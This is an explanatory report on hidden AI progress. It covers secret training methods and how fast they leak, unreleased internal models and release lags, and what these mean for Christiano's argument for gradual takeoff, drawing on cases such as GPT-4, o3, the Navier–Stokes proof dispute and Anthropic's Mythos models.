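# Hidden AI progress: secret methods, unreleased models and what markets can know about them

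## What is private AI slack, and why does it matter to the case for gradual progress?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do not release everything they build. A company usually has a new model for weeks or months before customers can use it, and companies keep many of their training methods secret. Governments may have systems that they never disclose. Hidden AI progress is capability that somebody already has but that the rest of the world cannot use and may not know exists.

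The subject matters to a long dispute about how suddenly AI will transform the world, which researchers call the debate over takeoff speed. Some expect gradual change, in which each year's systems improve somewhat on the last and everyone has time to see what is coming, while others expect sudden change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, traces the sudden view to a feedback loop in which AI that can do AI research would speed up its own improvement and could compress years of progress into months or weeks. The main argument for gradual change is that many firms are competing for the profits from better AI, so an easy improvement should not lie unused for long. That argument is weaker wherever competitors cannot see the improvement or cannot gain access to it.

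### Slack, public and private

Slack is AI capability that existing knowledge, models and hardware could already deliver but that is not yet in use. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives the example of a company that has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its engineers design better products every year, but it sells almost none of them. One day the chief executive notices and hires salespeople, and sales rise from near zero to millions of units. An outsider would think the company had suddenly become far more capable, though the products had been ready for years.

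In AI, slack is often a better way to use an existing model. Large language models had been on sale for well over a year when researchers showed in 2022 that the models solved many more arithmetic problems if prompted to reason step by step. The models had not changed, but few people had been getting this performance out of them. Once the researchers published the trick, anyone could use it, and the slack soon disappeared.

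Private slack is slack that only its holder or a few insiders know about or can use. It doesn't have to be secret, since a company can tell the public exactly what its new model does without letting outsiders use it.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the gradual view its best-known form. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, starts from a claim about inventions in general. Take any valuable thing, X:

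1. It is easier to figure out how to make a slightly worse version of X than to figure out how to make X.
2. The slightly worse version is almost as useful.
3. Many people are trying to make X.
4. So somebody makes the slightly worse version before anybody makes X.

By the same reasoning, before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to remake the world economy, somebody will build a slightly less powerful one that already brings almost as much growth and military capability. That AI will also have a slightly weaker predecessor, and so on back to today's systems. Christiano argues similarly that before there are systems that are great at improving AI, there will be mediocre ones, which will already have sped up research somewhat.

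Christiano also argues from investors' incentives. Suppose a group can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion for a weaker AI that could transform the world, because its owner would have earned enormous profits in those six months. The $10 billion system could arrive without warning only if every investor had passed up the $5 billion one.

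The usual reply to the case for gradual progress is based on human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans build spacecraft, so a small change in design seems to have produced a huge change in ability. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so a large unused potential could build up until a modest change released it. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should use up such potential as it appears. Alexander's example of a company without salespeople illustrates this answer. Slack builds up where nobody looks for it, or where those who find it have no reason to use it.

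The resulting prediction is that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows just under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

So "slow takeoff" is slow only by comparison. Christiano expects the critical period to last a few years and thinks governments and developers could easily mishandle it. In an online debate in September 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, Christiano said that individual AI projects would make sudden jumps all the time, but that the best system in a heavily funded field would rarely do so. On this view, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field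 that lone programmers had dominated.

Christiano says the argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He is not certain of its conclusion. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, and that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of his four-year doubling at 69 percent, which is close to Christiano's own view.

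In the 2021 debate, Christiano, the main proponent of the gradual view, said that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. He thus agrees that unused capability can build up and then come into use all at once. The two sides still disagree about how often people will leave it unused.

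### How the argument resembles market efficiency

Economists have a similar argument about share prices. Traders who learn that a share is too cheap buy it, which pushes up the price until the bargain is gone. The traders want profit, and accurate prices are a side effect. In the efficient-market argument about AI, unexploited improvements, or slack, are like underpriced shares. Many competing developers exploit them soon after they appear, so capability rises in small steps, although no developer is aiming for smooth progress. Economists distinguish versions of their hypothesis by whether prices reflect only public information or private information too, and the AI argument has a similar ambiguity. Yudkowsky reads Christiano's thesis as leaving no room for valuable secrets.

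Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in the discussion after the debate that unknown facts of physics can surprise traders even in an efficient market, because they cannot exploit what nobody has discovered. This objection to the gradual view is separate from private slack and would hold even if no company kept secrets. Slack is an opportunity already within reach, and when it is private, somebody knows about it or holds it while other traders are shut out.

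The efficient-market argument works only under four conditions.

1. Slack is visible. Competitors must know, or at least suspect, that there is an improvement to be had.
2. Several actors can act on it. They need the method or the model, and also the computing power and the staff. If only one firm has these, that firm's choices set the pace.
3. They want to profit from it. Steps 1 to 4 of Christiano's argument establish only that somebody *builds* the weaker system first. The world notices because the builder wants money and therefore sells it.
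4. They can use it in small steps. If half of an improvement is worth nothing, nobody will stop to collect half.

Nuclear weapons fail on all four counts. The United States government, with help from Britain and Canada, built the first atomic bombs in secret and with no plan to sell them. No rival could match the effort during the war, and a chain reaction that falls short of the critical point releases very little energy. Because the bomb fails on all four counts at once, it is poor evidence about the effect of secrecy alone. Rohin Shah, another participant in the discussion, attributed the jump to entirely new physics, and the bomb might have come just as suddenly if the work had been public.

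Christiano relied mainly on the scale of spending to support the second condition. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. It is hard to get far ahead of rivals who spend that much. But spending does less to support the first condition, because the more an improvement is worth, the more its owner gains by hiding it. A reader of the 2018 essay listed actual secrecy at the time among the arguments Christiano had not answered. The reader argued that a group might get well ahead, keep its information from leaking, and have every incentive to do so.

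### Which condition each kind of private slack breaks

A secret method breaks the first condition. Suppose a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power. This doubles its effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. The developer can act on the discovery, wants the profit, and can apply it gradually. Its rivals cannot copy the method because they do not know what it is, or even that it exists. Progress inside the firm may stay smooth while its lead grows, until the method leaks or someone else finds it.

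Internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model for real work such as coding and AI research, breaks the second. Rivals can usually guess that a better model exists, since every developer tests models before selling them, but they cannot use it. This affects the most sensitive step in Christiano's argument, because AI that speeds up AI research will do so first inside the companies that build it. The developer benefits through faster research, but for a while the sales and growth that should have warned everyone else do not appear.

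With measured but unreleased capability, the developer discloses that a model exists, or publishes its test scores, but keeps the model closed. The progress is visible, so rivals learn that the result is possible, which may be the most useful thing they could learn, and they can decide to spend more in pursuit of it. The fourth condition fails for everyone outside the developer, because customers get no intermediate versions and receive the whole accumulated gain at once on the day of release. Until then, the second condition fails for them too.

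Actors who do not seek profit break the third condition. An intelligence agency with an unusually good system for breaking into computers has no reason to sell it, and some reason to use it rarely, since each use might reveal it. Such an agency also tends to hide what it has, which usually breaks the first condition too, so the efficient-market argument is weaker here than for the other three kinds.

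The conditions can fail partly or temporarily. For example, a method known to three companies is partly visible, and a commercial developer that delays a release for safety reasons puts profit aside only for a while. How much slack can build up depends on how long the failure lasts.

### Seeing a capability and being able to use it

The table shows five levels of how much outsiders can know about a capability, each with an example from the history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

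| Step | What outsiders have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown outside | Nothing | GPT-4 in August 2022, when OpenAI had just finished training it |
| Rumoured | Unconfirmed reports | Q*, an unannounced research project that journalists described in November 2023 |
| Measured and published | Test scores, with almost no access | The reasoning model o3 in December 2024, four months before its release |
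| Open to a few | Use by selected people or organisations | GPT-3 in June 2020, when OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list |
| Public | Use by any paying customer | GPT-3 from November 2021, when OpenAI dropped the waiting list |

A capability does not have to go through these steps in order, and many models go from rumour to public release in a day. Some stay at the fourth step for a while because the developer has chosen trusted access, which means releasing them only to selected organisations.

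The first three steps differ in what outsiders can see, and the last two in who can use the model. Outsiders can learn about a model and get access to it in either order. In December 2024 anybody could read o3's scores, but hardly anybody could give it a task. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a new chatbot in its Bing search engine to early users. They had been using GPT-4 unknowingly for five weeks when Microsoft confirmed on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, that the chatbot ran on that model.

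Publishing a model's score also has different effects from letting people use the model. A score gives rivals a target and helps investors and governments plan, but it does not make anybody more productive. Use does, and it also reveals things the developer missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, relies on the assumption that users will probably, between them, find any ability the company fails to notice. Far fewer people experiment with a model kept inside the company, so it may contain slack that even its owner has not noticed.

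The DeepMind plan also rests on the expectation that business-as-usual scaling will produce no large discontinuity, partly because large jumps have been rare in the history of technology. It measures progress relative to inputs such as research effort, and doesn't assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time. If AI takes over much of the research, those inputs may grow rapidly, and capability with them. Progress could then be continuous in the plan's sense even if much of it happened within a few months, inside one company, between two public releases.

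### The public frontier and the internal frontier

The public frontier is the capability of the best model that ordinary customers can use on a given date. The internal frontier is the capability of the best model that exists inside any developer on that date, released or not. The internal frontier is always at least as high as the public one, since a released model also exists inside its developer. The gap between them understates private slack because it leaves out secret methods that nobody has yet used to train a model and abilities that nobody has yet found in existing models.

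*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises Christiano's position as the view that improvements will be "continuous and observable". Private slack matters mostly for the claim that they will be observable. Progress at the internal frontier could be continuous without outsiders being able to observe it, and what they observe depends on release decisions as well as research.

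Suppose a leading developer improves its best model by the same amount every month and releases each version six months late. The public frontier then improves just as steadily, six months behind. Now suppose the developer stops releasing for a year and then ships the newest model it has. Customers see no progress for twelve months and then eighteen months' worth in a day, even though progress inside the company was steady throughout. Christiano allowed for something like this in the 2021 debate. He expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of the steps set by "arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

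Competition limits how large those steps can get. If a rival is two months behind and keeps releasing models, customers stay only about two months behind the leader even when the leader releases nothing. But if the rival is two years behind because it lacks a method the leader has kept secret, its releases don't narrow the gap between the leader's private models and the public ones.

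## How long do secret AI methods stay secret?

A secret method can put the leader's rivals two years behind only if it stays secret that long. A method's leak time is how long it takes to reach its holder's rivals, by any route. Nobody has measured leak times in AI directly, because methods that are still secret don't appear in any data set. The evidence comes from a few documented leaks, several measurements of how quickly weaker developers match stronger ones, and research on older industries. It suggests that most methods leak within months rather than years, though the best-kept secrets are the hardest to study.

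### What developers keep to themselves

An algorithmic secret is knowledge that lets a developer build a more capable model with the same computing power. Some secrets concern the architecture, or the design of the network. A developer might, for example, save computation by having the model compare each word with only some of the earlier words. Others concern training methods, such as which practice problems to give the model and how to reward its answers. Secrets can also concern the data recipe, which covers the training material a developer collects, discards, pays experts to write and generates with other models.

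Architecture is the hardest of these to hide once a developer releases a model for download, because people need to know the model's structure to run it, whereas they don't need its data recipe. In June 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for download and explained how it had modified an attention method from its competitor DeepSeek. Yet *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed.

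Leading developers used to publish much more. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, in a public paper. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the sources of its training text. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the training method, citing competition and safety.

Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, as Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding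 Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper under the new rules.

An embargo only delays publication, and it applies only to papers that somebody has written and wants to publish. Outsiders cannot count the results that never reach that stage.

### How methods get out

The most ordinary way for secret methods to spread is for researchers to change jobs, and the leading AI companies hire heavily from one another. According to Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI researchers work, 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to do research. If so, the rules partly undermine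 secrecy by driving away people who know the secrets.

The law does little to stop this. California, where most of the big American developers have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). She dismissed an amended version in June, holding that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). The rulings leave open what the eight people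 told their new colleagues, so this way for secrets to spread is hard to document, though it is probably the most common.

Theft is better documented, at least when the thief is caught. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that Ding had taken hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China. According to the US Department of Justice, the trial evidence showed that he also meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. The case shows that one employee can take a large body of technical knowledge, but the secrets were about hardware, so it is not an example of a stolen training method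 helping a rival catch up.

Distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next word, but the industry uses the term loosely. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from at least 10 million alleged exchanges. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil its reasoning model R1 into smaller ones.

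Distilled models perform worse than the models they copy. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, while one distilled model scored 62.1 percent and a smaller one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI's essay concludes, on what it describes as patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so a developer can block it by keeping that model inside the company. Where distillation works, the original developer loses much of the advantage its secret method gave it, even though the method stays secret.

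Rivals can also work out a method for themselves. In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein shapes far better than earlier programs. Outsiders knew roughly how it worked but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3 percent on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. The team had probably not worked out everything DeepMind knew, but it came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with far less information than a full paper would have given it.

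RoseTTAFold's developers also had the advantage of knowing that the problem could be solved, and such knowledge is itself one way that secrets leak. A research group normally has to spread its effort over many ideas, most of which fail, and it may abandon a good one too early. Once a competitor has shown that something works, the group can concentrate on it and keep going after the first failures. Epoch AI's essay compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did.

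OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, shows how much competitors can learn from a hint. OpenAI released a preview of the model, o1, on 12 September 2024 without explaining its training in detail. DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, and several other developers followed within months. One essayist has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the basic result about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and finds this plausible.

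Hints should help most when there is an obvious approach that nobody has pushed hard enough. They help less when the result depends on a clever trick, because knowing that the trick exists does not reveal what it is. A rumour may be enough of a hint, as a mathematics dispute in September 2026 showed.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The official statement has four versions. Two ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, and two ask for a proof that a blowup can occur, allowing a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

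Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were working privately on blowups with a smooth force. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and put their drafts into Codex. On 15 August they obtained such a blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity and are somewhat easier to handle, but they did not announce it.

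OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It had just begun training a new internal model with unusually strong results in mathematics, and it set large groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. After about 50 hours, one group of nearly 100 agents had solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force, and OpenAI moved its resources to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents found a blowup with a smooth force. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September, about 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge had made their Euler result public.

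Buckmaster suspected this was no coincidence because, by his account, almost nobody else was pursuing the smooth-force approach. He says Alpöge had received tips that OpenAI had heard about their progress, and that when he asked the company whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions, he got no answer. Buckmaster also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

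OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. In its first statement, it added that "de-identified data" from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but the pair had been working on the problem for most of a year.

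The similarity between the proofs is weaker evidence than it looks. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, says its model solved the Euler problem in an entirely different way. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. But according to Quanta Magazine, that method came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, on which both teams relied heavily, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI had also told separate groups of agents to try each of the four official versions, so some would have tried an outside force anyway. It is unclear from the public evidence whether anything more specific reached the company.

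Nobody disputes the effect of the rumour. OpenAI's own account gives it as one of the two reasons for starting, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was curious whether its model could do it too. The rumour was also wrong, or at least exaggerated, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem and not the prize problem itself. OpenAI had a proof of the harder result 21 days after they got theirs. The mathematician Terence Tao drew the lesson that "even the rumor of someone working on a massive problem" can now set off an enormous AI effort, and warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

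This episode is an extreme case. A computer can check a mathematical proof within hours, so agents can try thousands of approaches and know when one succeeds. Testing a new way to train a large model takes a lot of computing power, and the results are often unclear. AI agents will probably shorten leak times most for methods that take little computing power to test.

### How fast rivals catch up

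Individual cases cannot show how long a secret method typically takes to leak. Researchers have instead measured how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

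The size of the gap depends on how "significantly" is defined. Because the index is uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated it many times from randomly redrawn test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI has found that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, which implies a similar gap of nearly seven months.

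The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. In mid-2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot simply download, but only four to six months behind on public ones. These figures come from 17 benchmarks and measure the time between the first closed model reaching each score threshold, such as 50 percent, and the first open model reaching it. The difference probably arises because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests, in which case the private figure is closer to the truth. That figure may still be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and some hosts run them badly.

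The gap is similar for hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that the model had to break into step by step. It did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as well on the networks as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The American government's counterpart, CAISI, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, and rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old, on overall ability.

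Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills. The best open model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The estimated gap is larger than AISI's, but the two organizations use different tests, so the difference does not show that open models have started to fall behind again. AISI had warned, though, that its result could not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

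### Why catching up is not the same as leaking

These measurements only approximate leak time, and they can be too long or too short. They count from the date a model goes on sale, but its developer has usually had the methods for some time by then (the release lag, covered in the next section). For example, Q\*, the subject of the November 2023 rumours, appears to have been an early form of the work behind o1. DeepSeek took 14 months to catch up counting from those rumours, compared with four counting from o1's release.

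Other errors make leak times look longer than they are. Leak times are measured up to the point when a rival releases its own model, but Epoch AI's essay points out that a competitor that learned a method instantly would still need perhaps three months to train with it. A competitor may also know the method but lack the chips to use it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

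Rivals can also catch up without learning the secret, by distilling the leader's model or having good ideas of their own. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives Z.ai's skill as the simplest explanation for how such a small model can match the leading public American ones. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. This suggests they don't have the leaders' complete recipes, which would let them skip most of that work.

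The measurements also leave out competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which matters most at the frontier. These companies hire from one another and have comparable resources, so methods may pass between them faster than to developers of open models. The story of Anthropic's two weeks with o1 fits this, but it is only a rumour.

Older industries give a rough check. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the new product or process worked within about a year. They learned through departing employees, informal contact between engineers, suppliers and customers, patent applications, and by taking products apart. Customers cannot take a closed AI model apart, and its developer need not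 patent its training method, but AI researchers change employers often and many of them live in the same few cities. A leak time of about a year would be roughly consistent with the AI evidence, after allowing for the months before release.

### How large the stock of secrets can get

Suppose a leading developer's new methods multiply its effective compute by g every year, and each method reaches rivals t years after the developer finds it. A rival with no methods of its own then knows what the leader knew t years ago. The leader has improved by a factor of g in each year since, so its advantage is g^t. This advantage stays the same size over time because new secrets replace leaked ones of equal value.

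| Yearly gain from new methods (g) | Edge if methods leak after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

The middle row uses the most common estimate of g. Epoch AI researchers calculated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g slightly less than 3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in early 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects both figures. It argues that many of the gains are optimisations for particular hardware or a particular model size, each of which is limited, and that others come from better data or from changes that nobody can sensibly express as efficiency. Epoch AI's data also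 end in 2023, before reasoning models. So 3 is a working figure, and the two-year column is the least reliable because it uses g squared, which magnifies any error.

Another reason the formula probably overstates the advantage is that estimates of g cover progress from every source, including methods that developers published or that several of them found at the same time. If half of each year's improvement (measured in doublings) comes from such shared methods, a one-year leak time gives a 1.7-fold edge instead of a 3-fold one.

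Rivals' own secrets reduce a leader's net edge. If the leader's private methods multiply its effective compute by 3 and a rival's multiply its own by 2, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.5. If both companies' methods multiply compute by 3, neither is ahead. But if those methods are different and work together, each company could triple its effective compute again by learning the other's. Two equally matched companies can therefore both be missing large gains, and their nearly identical test scores would not reveal it.

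Leak times also vary from method to method, and the methods that leak slowly account for most of the edge from secrecy. Suppose methods improve by a factor of g = 3 each year, with half of each year's improvement leaking after three months and the other half after two years. The total edge is then about 3.4 times. The two-year secrets provide a factor of 3, and the three-month secrets add only about 15 percent. This is a reason for caution about the documented cases, because they leave out methods that are still secret.

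If g is 3, a developer's secrets would have to last slightly more than two years to match the tenfold advantage in computing power that Epoch AI's essay describes. If they leaked after six months, the length of DeepMind's embargo, they would help the developer less than doubling its computing power would.

A developer could build a larger stock of secret methods by guarding them better. If it increased the time they take to leak from six months to two years, its rivals would receive nothing new for 18 months, and its edge would grow from 1.7 times to 9 times. After that, leaks would resume at their old pace and the edge would stop growing.

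## How far ahead are the models that companies keep inside?

Measurements of how fast rivals catch up leave out the release lag, the time between a model's first substantial use inside its developer and its public release. If a developer uses a closed model for three and a half months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after release, the open models are seven and a half months behind the developer.

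### Choosing the dates

A new model can have five dates: when training ends, when staff start using it, when the developer announces it, when selected outsiders get access, and when anyone can buy it. The last three are easy to find. A release lag should start when staff begin using the model, but developers seldom publish that date.

The lag for GPT-4 depends heavily on this choice. It is about seven months from the end of training to public release, or about six to the model's unannounced debut in Bing. Counting from the announcement gives zero, because OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on the same day. The release lag in the strict sense was probably somewhat under seven months, but OpenAI has not said when its staff began relying on the model.

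The date when training ends is also vague. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions and carry out long tasks, and staff can use early versions during this later training.

Another difficulty is that staff and customers may not get the same model. OpenAI published scores for o3 in December 2024, but the o3 it sold from April 2025 was a different version. Anthropic never put Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in the spring of 2026, on general sale. In such cases, one can instead look for the date when the public could first buy a model about as capable. That date is also a better measure of the gap between the internal and public frontiers, because a rival's model can close the gap too.

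| Model | Earliest known date inside the developer | Announcement | Access for selected outsiders | General release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | 14 March 2023 | 7 February 2023 (in Bing, unannounced) | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months from the end of training |
| o3 | Unknown | 20 December 2024 | December 2024 (safety testers) | 16 April 2025 | At least 4 months |
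| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (staff use) | 7 April 2026 | By 26 March 2026 | None, but the comparable Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks, counting to Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 at the earliest | 1 September 2026 | August 2026 at the latest (outside testers) | 1 September 2026 | At most 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 (staff use) | 14 August 2026 | None known | None planned | Still running |

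The starting date for Fable 5.1 is inferred from the end date of the model's knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, gives that date as June 2026, so the finished model cannot be older than that. The table cannot show whether release lags are getting shorter, because it measures them from different kinds of starting dates. GPT-4's seven months, for example, include work that OpenAI did before the model was of much use to anyone.

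### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

The Mythos models are the best-documented recent case, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the date staff got the model. During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually strong. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff then received an early version on 24 February 2026.

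Outsiders learned about the model by accident, because Anthropic had left descriptions of it in a publicly searchable data store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the leak on 26 March, and the company confirmed that early-access customers were already testing the model. A spokesperson called it "the most capable we've built to date" (Fortune, 2026). A leaked draft of the announcement called the model Claude Mythos. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that a second version of the post called it Capybara, so the company was apparently still choosing between names.

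Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after staff started using it. It restricted outside access mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only a limited set of partners that maintain important software could use it, and only for cyber defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making it generally available.

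On 9 June the company released a newer model in two configurations with the same weights (trained parameters). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how they differ. Claude Fable 5, the version for everyone, comes with classifiers, programs that look for requests on certain subjects. When they detect one, Anthropic's apps pass it to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards removed, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. Fortune described Fable 5 as the first widespread release of a model from the more powerful class.

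After 15 weeks, customers had thus received only some of the model's abilities. Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 at hacking, because the classifiers pass such requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on the same kinds of test. In September, just over six months after staff had received Mythos Preview, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, but it kept blocking other hacking tasks.

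The classifiers also cover frontier AI development, such as building the software for large training runs or designing AI chips, because Anthropic was worried about speeding up developers who might take fewer precautions. A rival that bought Fable 5 in June got a much better general assistant, but it got Opus 4.8 for this kind of work. The release lag therefore continued after the release date for the ability that matters most to takeoff speed.

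The classifiers also look for distillation attempts, so they may slow copying. Anthropic does not claim that its safeguards are perfect, and it says that breaking the ones against hacking is extremely difficult but possible.

### Measuring the lead in capability

A company's internal lead can be measured in capability as well as in release lag, and the two may differ. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from internal test results. Before Mythos Preview, its best score had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. That gain would take about six months at the earlier rate.

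On 24 February, 19 days after releasing its best public model, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview, which was roughly six months ahead of that model. The early version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic tested for the April score, so the lead may have been smaller at first. The lead is similar for hacking alone. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build working attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

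How fast progress appears also depends on the dates chosen. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were announced two months apart, and a gain of 8 points in that time is a rate of about 48 points a year, three times the earlier pace. If Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, customers waited four months for the same gain, a rate of about 24 points a year, or one and a half times the earlier pace. Some of that gain reached them earlier through Opus 4.8, so the progress they saw was smoother still.

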